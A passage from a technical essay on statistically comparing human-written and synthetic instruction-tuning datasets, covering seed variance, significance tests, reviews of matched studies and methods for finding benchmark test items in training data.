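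Wang found that answer noise is usually larger than question noise in paired comparisons, so averaging over several answers to each question can help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, an unpaired comparison with single answers needs a difference of about 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4.

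A team could instead remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next token. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of these chances is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4, and collecting more answers per question cannot reduce it.

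### Training again with another seed

The paired interval compares two particular models, but the team wants to compare two datasets. Suppose it trains each arm with three seeds, the averages differ by six points, and the standard deviation between seeds (their typical distance from the average) is 1.5 points in each arm. The standard error from seeds alone is √(1.5²/3 + 1.5²/3) = 1.22 points. Combining this with the question error of 1.47 points gives √(1.47² + 1.22²) = 1.91 points, which is slightly too high because it counts some answer noise twice.

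Six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier should be about 2.07 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval roughly 2 to 10 points. The synthetic arm probably leads on this benchmark, but the team cannot tell whether it leads by three points or nine. A test that only ranked the six runs by score would be weaker. If the datasets were equally good, there would be a 10% chance that all three runs of one arm scored higher than all three runs of the other. With four seeds per arm, the chance of a complete separation like this falls to about 3%.

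These calculations assume that scores scatter fairly evenly around their average, but an occasional bad run can break that assumption. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 59,000 mostly synthetic examples of reasoning in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The low-scoring run omitted the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting errors may explain much of its lower score. Because of this result, Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

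They also calculated how many seeds per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ when the standard deviation is σ:

2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)².

With their σ of 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting one of 3.2 points needs about 40. With a σ of 1.5, a three-point difference would need six. But their three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Their model also sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and other designs may vary less between seeds.

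Several recent measurements are closer to 1.5. In *Routing by Analogy* (2026), the standard deviation across seeds was 1.89 points on GPQA, 1.02 on MMLU and 0.51 on USMLE, a medical licensing test. *PRISM* (2026), which studies how to organize teams of AI agents, trained each arm three times. Its largest standard deviation was 1.94, and most were below 0.6. The average over its benchmarks varied by at most 0.20 within an arm. Over the three seeds, a lead of 0.34 points on the arithmetic test MultiArith shrank to 0.06.

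Small test sets can make retraining look more erratic than it is. In one setting of *InstructReplay* (2026), three runs of the same method changed the MMLU score by −4.56, −4.56 and −0.35 points. These changes are multiples of about 0.35, as expected with a subset of 285 questions, so the largest is a difference of 13 answers.

Retraining with the same recipe changes individual answers more than it changes the total score. Two runs of one recipe in *zip2zip++* (2026) scored 67.8 and 66.0 on GSM8K but disagreed on 240 of the 1,319 questions, or 18%. The arms in the running example disagree on 22%, so retraining alone might produce most of that disagreement. The evidence for a real difference is how unevenly the disagreements split, which is 140 to 80 in the running example, compared with 132 to 108 between the two runs of the same recipe. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro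 and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, also found substantial seed effects on both scores and individual predictions, using two collections of language-understanding tests.

A paired test on single runs can't replace training with new seeds. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. The test showed significant differences more often than noise from the questions and answers would produce on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, and less often on HellaSwag.

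### Drawing another subset

If the team draws 10,000 examples from a larger synthetic collection, it should draw several subsets and train on each. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, drew three non-overlapping subsets of 5 million tokens from each synthetic corpus and reported the spread between them. Overlap between subsets would hide some of the variation. Two random draws of 10,000 from Dolly's 15,000 examples share about 6,700, so the resulting models will tend to be more alike than models trained on two separately written collections. A second run of the generator is the synthetic equivalent of a separately written collection.

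*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) repeated the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks with newly drawn examples. The median change in accuracy was 2 to 3 points with 50 to 500 examples and about 1 point with 5,000. But the median change was still 2.6 points with no training examples, so something besides the choice of examples must have varied. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used a cleaner design, in which five training runs shared a recipe and token budget and differed only in the sampled documents.

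Random subsets are also the right comparison for a dataset whose makers claim to have selected the best examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept the 15,607 examples rated highest for reasoning structure, and the resulting model scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a random subset of the same size. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested several selection methods on FLAN, Dolly, Alpaca and an Evol-Instruct set, with three random draws for each size. No method consistently beat random selection across their benchmarks.

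### Questions that come in groups

Miller's basic formula assumes that questions are independent. But reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this. To calculate it, the analyst subtracts the average lead from each question's difference, adds up the results for each passage, squares each passage's total, and sums the squares. The analyst then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of questions.

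If the 1,000 items came in 250 groups of four, and the difference between the arms were always the same within a group, the standard error would double to 2.94 points and the interval would widen to 0.2–11.8 points. With a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the standard error would be 1.86 points. For single-model scores on real benchmarks, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, but by only 1.10 on another reading test. Translations of the same problem also form a group. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems in ten languages, and clustering multiplied its standard error by 1.88.

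### What a 30-question competition can resolve

Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points and a six-point lead is about two answers. If two datasets are equally good, each arm has an even chance of being the correct one on any question that only one of them gets right. If there are five such questions and the synthetic arm gets them all, the two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance) is 6.3%. With six, it is 3.1%. When each arm answers each question once, the smallest lead that can pass the 5% threshold is therefore six questions, or 20 points, and it passes only if the public arm gets no question right that the synthetic arm gets wrong.

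The usual formulas for error bars are also unreliable at this size. A model that answers all 30 questions correctly has a calculated standard error of zero, which would imply certainty about its accuracy on other questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that these error bars are usually far too narrow for small benchmarks. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

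Averaging repeated answers helps with part of the problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics tests, without retraining them, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably a range between runs, because a score based on independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The paper recommends at least ten runs. Averaging eight answers per question may not be enough to detect a small difference. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three eight-answer averages for Qwen3-1.7B on the 2024 AIME of 43.8, 47.5 and 42.9.

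Ten runs per model are enough to distinguish some fine-tuned models on one year's questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured OpenThinker-7B at 30.5 on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 6.2, and Bespoke-Stratos-7B at 20.3, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The standard error of the difference is √(6.2²/10 + 4.3²/10) = 2.4 points, so random variation in the models' answers does not explain the ten-point gap. A third model, s1.1-7B, scored 19.0, too close to Bespoke-Stratos-7B to rank the two. Both arms of a comparison should also run on the same hardware and software, since one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

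More runs on the same questions cannot show that the gap would persist on other competition questions. If the true difference between two models varied across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error from having only 30 questions would be 4.6 points, however many answers the team sampled. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compared AIME questions from 1983 to 2025 and found that most models did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams. The 1994 exam is old, so a low score on one year's exam does not necessarily mean that the model had seen the others. Random halves of a small benchmark, such as the 125-item halves of the MuSR mystery benchmark that Spiesberger and colleagues used, could also differ in difficulty by chance.

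### Many benchmarks, many attempts

A team that tests many benchmarks will find some significant differences by luck. With the 22 benchmarks in *OpenDataArena*, two equally good datasets would differ significantly at the 5% level on at least one benchmark 68% of the time, if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it from 5% to 0.23%. At a standard error of 1.47, a lead would then have to exceed about 4.5 points, so the six-point lead passes and a three-point lead does not. Naming one main benchmark before training avoids most of this loss of sensitivity.

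Reporting the best of several synthetic recipes inflates the score itself, by an amount that depends on how many the team tried. Suppose all the recipes are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best one will exceed the average by these amounts:

| Recipes tried | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
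| 20 | 2.8 points |

If the team tried 20 synthetic recipes and trained once on the public set, picking the best recipe could account for almost half of a six-point lead. An interval calculated from the winning run alone would be centred too high. Retraining the winning recipe with new seeds removes the luck of that run, but the recipe may still happen to suit the questions used to pick it. This is another reason to choose the recipe without using the final test questions.

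*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran its entire recipe search three times and reported the median result instead of the best. The searches scored 42.23, 42.28 and 41.69, all above the strongest competing method's 40.54, which makes it less likely that the lead came from one lucky search. But each search chose from 15 full evaluations, and if those evaluations used the reported test questions, all three scores would be inflated and could still agree closely.

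Choosing the best checkpoint creates the same bias, but it is usually smaller because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training and tend to have similar scores. Averaging their scores removes the need to choose one. Wang compared two training runs on 500 software-repair tasks. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with a single checkpoint from each run, and 3.5 with each task's results averaged over five consecutive checkpoints.

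## What matched comparisons of human and synthetic instructions have found

Since 2023, researchers have compared human and synthetic instructions on shared base models, with conflicting results. Human-written instructions did better in some studies and synthetic ones in others, while a test of 62 question sources showed no consistent advantage for either. Much of the conflict arises because the studies often changed the responses along with the instructions, or used test questions that resembled the training data on one side of the comparison.

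### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained LLaMA 13B on each of 12 instruction datasets. They put all the data in one chat format and counted only the response tokens in the loss, but they did not match the amount of data. They cut two collections to 100,000 examples, and the rest ranged from 15,011 examples (Dolly) to 210,311 (Baize, a set of ChatGPT conversations).

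Five of the tests have automatic scoring: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), and TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages). The sixth is AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 chooses between the model's response and one from text-davinci-003.

| Training set | Instructions by | Responses by | Average of the five automatic tests | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT (research questions with written-out reasoning) | people | people | 39.5 | 6.0 |
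| ShareGPT | people | models | 36.3 | 70.5 |
| Dolly | people | people | 33.9 | 13.7 |
| None (the base model) | – | – | 33.6 | – |
| GPT4-Alpaca | a model | GPT-4 | 32.5 | 63.1 |
| Alpaca | a model | text-davinci-003 | 30.4 | 21.9 |

The comparison between Dolly and GPT4-Alpaca depends on one test, AlpacaEval. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues averaged all six tests, the synthetic GPT4-Alpaca led by 37.6 to 30.5. Without AlpacaEval, Dolly leads by 1.4 points. AlpacaEval win rates also had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's responses, so a high win rate may reflect long and varied answers as well as good ones.

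Both Alpaca sets left the model below its starting average on the automatic tests. On GSM8K, the base model scored 14.5, the Dolly model 18.0 and the Alpaca model 9.5, so more than half of Dolly's 8.5-point lead came from Alpaca making the model worse. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suggest that training on data with little step-by-step reasoning makes a model lose some of its ability to reason that way. One dataset can therefore outscore another because it did less damage, which a team will miss unless it also tests the base model.

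Most of the CoT-trained model's lead comes from GSM8K, where it scored 40.0, 13 points above the model trained on any other single dataset. Wang, Ivison and colleagues attribute this to training data that contains many tasks of that kind. Without a second arithmetic test, it is unclear how much of the score reflects broader skill and how much reflects familiarity with the task. AlpacaEval has a similar problem, because 188 of its 805 instructions come from an Open Assistant evaluation and Open Assistant is one of the 12 training sets. The model trained on it won 58.1% of its comparisons. But another 252 instructions come from the Self-Instruct evaluation, and the model trained on Self-Instruct won only 5.0%, so a shared origin between training and test data is not enough to produce a high score.

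### Equal samples and a possible advantage for the public arm

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, matched the number of examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each of two human-made and two synthetic datasets, repeated this with three random samples, and averaged the results. The main test was 1,000 examples from FLAN 2021, the templated collection that Wei, Bosma and colleagues built. The second used Instructions in the Wild, a set of user requests. These are the ROUGE scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

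| Training set | FLAN 2021 | Instructions in the Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (human-made) | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Cleaned Alpaca (synthetic) | 0.121 | 0.191 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions (human-made) | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| Self-Instruct (synthetic) | 0.051 | 0.069 |

In Das and colleagues' experiment, Dolly did best on FLAN and Cleaned Alpaca did best on the second test. A measure of similarity in meaning put the same sets first. Das and colleagues write that both human-made sets scored higher than both synthetic ones, but their figures contradict this. Cleaned Alpaca, which is synthetic, beat the human-made Super-NaturalInstructions on both tests and scored more than twice as high as Dolly on the second.

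Super-NaturalInstructions, one of the public arms, could have benefited from overlap with the test, because it shares some source datasets with FLAN 2021, including RTE, COPA and WinoGrande. The two may not share individual questions, and Das and colleagues do not discuss the overlap. Wang, Ivison and colleagues left Super-NaturalInstructions out of their mixture of human data because FLAN V2 already contained most of its tasks, but FLAN V2 is later and larger than FLAN 2021. Any benefit from the overlap was too small to lift Super-NaturalInstructions above Cleaned Alpaca, since it scored a third lower on FLAN. Overlap is also unlikely to explain Dolly's lead, because Databricks employees wrote Dolly's prompts from scratch.

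Human data had a more obvious advantage in a Chinese study, *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers assembled examples for ten abilities, such as biology, code and role-play, and had annotators check or revise them. They trained Chinese-LLaMA models on up to 10,000 of these examples and, separately, on up to 41,000 Alpaca instructions with GPT-4 responses. Average scores kept rising with more human-curated data but not with more synthetic data.

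However, ten of the 13 tests used held-out questions from the same sources as the human-curated examples, and Song and colleagues also used questions from those sources to choose each model's checkpoint. On open-ended tasks, a model scored a point if it assigned the reference answer a higher probability than deliberately damaged versions of it, which also favours models trained on similar answers. The other three tests, professional qualification exams from a separate benchmark called C-Eval, are better evidence, although the human-curated data also included exam questions. The study shows that this synthetic set was a poor substitute for training on examples of those ten tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about general skill.

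### Changing the instructions while keeping the teacher

In each of these studies, different writers responded to the human and synthetic instructions. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of the instructions. They took about 454,000 opening requests from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and replaced the original replies with new ones, one set written by Llama-3.1-405B and another by the much smaller Gemma-2-27B. They compared the results with Magpie datasets, in which a model writes both the instructions and the responses.

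The test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that a GPT-4 model scores from 1 to 10. This table compares the human instructions answered by Llama-3.1-405B with the strongest Magpie set, whose teacher was the smaller Llama-3.1-70B:

| Base model | Human instructions | Magpie |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.79 | 6.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.10 | 5.61 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 6.49 | 6.85 |

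The training sets in these runs differed in three ways besides the source of their instructions. The human-instruction set was about 50% larger, had a stronger teacher and contained only single-turn examples, whereas the Magpie set contained longer conversations. The last difference probably explains the OLMo result. The model trained on human instructions scored higher than the Magpie model on the first turn (7.50 to 7.16) but lower on the second (5.39 to 6.50).

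Ma, Mizuki and colleagues also compared human and synthetic instructions on Llama-3.1-8B using equal numbers of examples. With Llama-3.1-405B as the teacher for both sets and 49,052 examples in each, the model scored 6.20 with human instructions and 5.61 with synthetic ones. With Gemma-2-27B as the teacher and 200,000 examples in each, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. The researchers conclude that the gap "arises solely from differences in the instructions".

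That conclusion is too strong, because they reduced their own set by keeping the responses that a model rated highest. For the smaller comparison, they kept 49,052 of about 453,000, or one in nine. Unless the Magpie set was selected as strictly, part of the 0.59-point lead may come from selection. Drawing random subsets of the human-instruction data would settle this. Comparing the best ninth of each pool would too, but it would require a much larger synthetic pool.

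Leakage could also favour the human instructions. The LMSYS conversations took place from April to August 2023 on two public sites, including Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models. The same research group introduced Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, so visitors testing a chatbot could have pasted in MT-Bench questions. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues removed toxic conversations and duplicates but do not mention searching for test questions. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so a few matches could matter. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* also proposes using the conversations to create new benchmark questions, which could lead to overlap with later tests.

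Guha and colleagues tested many more instruction sources, all with the same teacher and number of examples. Their best synthetic and human mathematics sources scored almost the same. In code, good sources included human questions from a Stack Exchange forum about writing very short programs. In science, physics questions from Stack Exchange averaged 43.2, and questions that a model extracted from organic chemistry textbooks averaged 45.3. They found no clear pattern by type of source.

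The choice of source still mattered a great deal. Across all eight benchmarks, the best code source averaged 38.8 and the worst 21.6. A team that compares one human source with one synthetic source could therefore find a large lead in either direction and wrongly attribute it to who wrote the questions. Mixing more sources did not help, as the top 16 code sources gave an overall average of 36.4, compared with 41.3 for the top two. Variety of sources alone therefore doesn't explain why some instruction sets work better.

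Even with this design, a source may score well because its problems resemble the test questions. The best mathematics source, OpenMath-2-Math, contains problems that a model wrote based on training questions from the MATH benchmark, and one of the three mathematics tests was a set of 500 MATH questions. That resemblance could explain its narrow lead over human-written questions.

### Changing the responses while keeping the instructions

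The effect of the response writer is easier to isolate, because GPT4-Alpaca uses the same 52,002 instructions as Alpaca but replaces the text-davinci-003 responses with GPT-4's. In the LLaMA 13B experiments, the GPT-4 responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate, which is judged by GPT-4, from 21.9% to 63.1%. They raised the average of the other five tests, which are scored automatically, only from 30.4 to 32.5. GSM8K improved by 7 points and HumanEval by almost 7, while TyDiQA fell by almost 8. The average response also grew from 65 to 162 tokens.

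Ma, Mizuki and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the original LMSYS replies, choosing the best reply whenever an instruction had several, and the model scored 4.15 on MT-Bench. It scored 6.82 when they trained it on new responses from Llama-3.1-405B instead. Both training sets drew on the same human-written requests, so the 2.67-point gain comes almost entirely from the responses. That gain is about four times the lead that human instructions had over Magpie's when both had the same teacher.

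A teacher's own test scores do not reliably predict how well its students will do. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, but Guha and colleagues got better results by training students on QwQ-32B's responses. The best teacher can also change with the language. With English instructions, Gemma-2-9B scored slightly higher when trained on responses from Llama-3.1-405B than on those from Gemma-2-27B (6.79 against 6.58). When Ma, Mizuki and colleagues translated the instructions into Japanese, Gemma-2-9B scored 5.14 with Llama's responses and 6.49 with Gemma-2-27B's. A finding about "synthetic data" from one teacher in one language may therefore not apply to other teachers or languages.

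Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, studied how the source of the responses affects variety. They paired Dolly's human instructions with the original human responses, responses from a single Llama model, or responses from several models of similar size. They then fine-tuned the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 on the data. The synthetic responses were about three times as long as the human ones (an average of 243 against 79) but less varied in wording.

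Models fine-tuned on responses from several teachers predicted held-out human answers better than models fine-tuned on responses from a single teacher, and their output was more varied. An accuracy benchmark can miss these benefits. But Schaffelder and Gatt did not measure benchmark accuracy, and the held-out answers came from Dolly itself. Their results show that a single teacher can narrow a model's output, but not that using several would raise its test scores.

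### Comparing whole mixtures

The large mixtures that developers use are rarely all human or all synthetic. Tulu combines requests from real users with prompts from GPT-4o, while SmolTalk includes a large Magpie set and other synthetic tasks. Djuhera and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1 points higher when trained on SmolTalk than on Tulu, but both mixtures are partly synthetic, and their balance of tasks differs. Mathematics makes up 36% of Tulu and 23% of SmolTalk.

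Tulu led SmolTalk on the HumanEval programming test, 58.5 to 54.5. This four-point gap is about seven of the 164 problems, and a paired comparison with one answer per problem typically needs a gap of eight points. On a smaller base model, SmolLM2-1.7B, Tulu averaged 35.2 overall and SmolTalk 35.5. Neither result is a strong reason to prefer one mixture's way of obtaining instructions.

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSS-Synth*, compared a new synthetic set on the humanities and social sciences with 14 others. To make their set, a model cleaned up web documents, wrote an instruction to fit each one, and then answered the instruction with the document in view. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 230,000 examples from each set, or on the whole set if it was smaller. These results are averages over eight abilities:

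| Training set | Instructions by | Average | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSS-Synth | a model | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| WebR-Pro | a model | 55.5 | 49.5 |
| Magpie | a model | 54.6 | 42.6 |
| WildChat (conversations with ChatGPT) | people | 51.7 | 32.4 |
| None (the base model) | – | 50.7 | 32.0 |

Almost all of HSS-Synth's lead over WebR-Pro comes from writing and emotional perception. Without those two abilities, HSS-Synth averages 58.6 and WebR-Pro 58.2. Claude models graded most of the writing and emotion tests, and HSS-Synth's responses average 1,635 tokens, compared with 460 for WebR-Pro and 422 for WildChat. HSS-Synth scored lower than both on commonsense reasoning. The data may well teach better writing, but its advantage is narrower than the overall average suggests.

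WildChat's low score is weak evidence against human instructions, because its responses came from ChatGPT and HSS-Synth's from a much newer Qwen3 model. The experiments in which Peng and colleagues changed one part of their own method are more informative. The average score was 55.2 when the teacher answered the instructions without seeing the source documents and 57.8 when it saw them. The instructions and teacher stayed the same, so this 2.6-point gain comes from the responses.

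### Why the findings differ

The synthetic data in these studies came from very different teacher models, ranging from GPT-3 for Self-Instruct to much stronger recent models. A human-made dataset that beat Self-Instruct in 2024 might not beat one generated by a current teacher. The human data also varied, since people often wrote both the instructions and the responses in the earlier studies, whereas Ma, Mizuki and colleagues kept only the human instructions. Their results support combining human instructions with model responses, which is compatible with older results in which fully human datasets lost.

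The ranking of datasets also depends on the test. Research collections such as FLAN resemble benchmarks with short, fixed answers, while conversational datasets resemble chat tests. Training on FLAN V2 raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score from 42.3 to 50.6, the best result of the 12 datasets, but the trained model won only 3.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, the worst result.

Many of the researchers were also evaluating their own datasets. Song, Ma, Peng and their colleagues each reported that their own set did better than the alternatives. These results may still be right, but developers know their own data best and can keep adjusting it until it does well, while they usually take rival sets as they find them. The 12-dataset comparison is partly an exception, because the two sets with the lowest averages, Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct, came from its lead researcher's earlier projects.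 Independent replications that tuned every arm equally would show how much the developers' choices contributed.

### What the studies establish about quality

The studies agree most on the importance of the responses. In several experiments that kept the instructions fixed, changing the teacher model or the information it received altered the results. The evidence on instructions is less consistent. Human requests beat Magpie's on MT-Bench, though selection may have contributed, and Guha and colleagues found good and bad sources of both human and synthetic instructions. These results don't support a general rule that either people or models write better instructions.

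It is also unclear how much the accuracy of the responses matters. Das and colleagues made half of the responses in a training set wrong, for example by swapping "True" and "False" or changing numbers, and the model trained on the damaged version of Super-NaturalInstructions did worse. But when Guha and colleagues used a GPT model to filter out mathematics responses that seemed wrong, the score was 61.4, compared with 64.8 for a random selection of the same size. Gao and colleagues, however, gained two points from a similar filter. One possible explanation is that a long solution can teach useful steps even if its final answer is wrong, while a wrong short answer offers less to learn from. A filter may also remove the hardest problems.

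High ratings do not guarantee useful data either. Djuhera and colleagues built an 80,000-example mixture from parts of Tulu and SmolTalk, keeping only examples with top-rated instructions and highly rated responses. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower overall when fine-tuned on this mixture than on a representative sample of 100,000 SmolTalk examples. The mixture was smaller, but the model's poor scores on code and instruction-following suggest that selecting by rating had also upset the balance of tasks.

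Leakage could still explain most of the leads. Guha and colleagues checked every source against their benchmarks and removed examples that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test question or closely matched its spelling. Peng and colleagues report no 13-token overlap for HSS-Synth but don't report overlap for the 14 rival sets. Djuhera and colleagues relied on checks by the makers of Tulu and SmolTalk. Tulu's check, described in *Tulu 3* (2024), looked for eight-token sequences shared between the prompts and the project's own evaluations, so it may not cover all 14 benchmarks that Djuhera and colleagues used. All of these methods look for similar wording, so they can miss test questions that have been paraphrased.

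Comparisons that keep the instructions fixed are less vulnerable to leakage, because any leaked question appears in both arms. Leakage can still bias them if the answers differ. If Alpaca contained a test question, GPT-4 might have answered it correctly where text-davinci-003 had not, and only the model trained on GPT-4's answers would have learned the right one. When the instruction sets differ, a leaked question may appear in only one arm, so researchers should at least search both arms for test questions.

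| Study | Model trained | Examples per arm | Main result | Search for test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ivison and colleagues | LLaMA 13B | 15,011 to 210,311 | Dolly or GPT4-Alpaca leads, depending on AlpacaEval | None described |
| Song and colleagues | Chinese-LLaMA | Up to 10,000 human, 41,000 synthetic | Human-curated data led, mostly on tests from its own sources | None described |
| Das and colleagues | Llama 2 | 10,000 | Dolly led on one test, Cleaned Alpaca on the other | None described |
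| Ma, Mizuki and colleagues | Four base models | 49,052 to about 453,000 | Human instructions led on three of the four models | None described |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, SmolLM2-1.7B | About 1 million | SmolTalk slightly ahead of Tulu | By the datasets' makers |
| Schaffelder and Gatt | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, instruction-trained | Up to about 13,500 | Several teachers preserved more variety than one | None described; no accuracy benchmarks |
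| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31,600 | No consistent lead for human or synthetic questions | All arms |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Up to about 230,000 | HSS-Synth led, mainly on writing and emotion | Reported for HSS-Synth only |

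## Searching the training data for test items

Most of the studies compared above describe no search for test items. A team that has both datasets can run this search before training. The quickest search looks only for shared wording. More thorough searches compare meaning and have a language model read the closest pairs.

### Matching word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. An n-gram filter flags a training example if it shares any n-gram with the benchmark. OpenAI looked for 13-word runs in GPT-3's data and 50-character runs in GPT-4's, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

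One GSM8K question opens with "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and asks what Janet earns by selling the eggs left over after breakfast and baking. If a worksheet in the training data copies this question but changes the price of an egg, it still shares more than ten consecutive words with the original, so a 10-gram filter catches it. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the question, and the new version opens with "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the answer are the same, but the two versions share at most four consecutive words, so the filter misses it.

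A question of w words contains w − n + 1 n-grams, and changing one word breaks at most n of them. Changing every tenth word therefore defeats a 10-gram filter, however long the question is. A filter that matches shorter runs would catch more rewordings but would also flag more texts that share only a common phrase with the question.

Even a ten-word match can be false. Some MMLU questions give two statements and offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Counting the option letters, these make a run of 12 words, so two different questions about group theory matched in Yang and colleagues' search. Removing the answer options before searching prevents such matches.

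### Comparing meaning with embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The program computes a vector for every test item and training example and flags the pairs above a chosen threshold. This can catch the reworded question about Janet's ducks.

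The similarity threshold is hard to choose. Abstract algebra questions resemble one another even when they are different problems, while a reworded sociology question can look very different from the original. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 might suit algebra but would miss rewordings in sociology, and that 0.4 would produce many false matches in algebra. Translated questions are also hard to match unless the embedding model is multilingual.

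### Adding a model judge

Yang and colleagues therefore used the embeddings only to find candidates. For each test item, their program retrieves the k most similar training examples and prompts GPT-4 to classify whether each one is a rewording of the item. This way, GPT-4 has to process only a few pairs per test item instead of the whole dataset.

The methods were tested on three MMLU subjects with 200 pairs of questions, half of them rewordings and half random pairs. The scores below are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates) with recall (the share of duplicates that the method flags).

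| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gram filter | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding model | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Embeddings and GPT-4 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 10-gram filter, because the procedure reworded each question until a filter of this type no longer caught it. It is also an easy test for the other methods, because two random questions are much simpler to tell apart than a test item and its nearest neighbours in a large dataset.

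Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, set a harder test. Xin compared almost 1.7 million problems from 16 public mathematics collections with six benchmarks. The collections are for reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct answers, but the search problem is the same as in SFT. Two reviewers labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing the similarity scores or the decisions of the removal rules. These are the results on datasets and test questions that Xin had set aside:

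| Rule for flagging a pair | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Same text apart from formatting | 100% | 7% |
| Same text or much shared wording | 70% | 30% |
| Either of these, or similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Either of these, or similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Either of these, or similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Search with a model judge | 98% | 98% |

No similarity threshold reached 90% on both measures. Xin also reviewed every candidate match for 80 training problems. The 0.80 rule would have removed 59 of them, including 52 that were not the same problem as any test item. The judge-based rule would have removed six. None of these was a confirmed mistake and one was unclear, but six is too few to show that the rule is safe.

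Recall in this study counts only duplicates that at least one of the searches found, so true recall is probably lower. Reliability also depended on the dataset. In the other part of Xin's sample, the shared-wording rule had a precision of only 18%. A filter that works well on the public arm may therefore work badly on the synthetic one.

### Test items in synthetic and public sets

Yang and colleagues applied the judge-based search to real training sets, looking at the single closest training example for each test item. The table shows some of the results:

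| Training set | Source of the data | Benchmark | Test items with a match | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | a model | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | a model | HumanEval | 13 of 164 | 7.9% |
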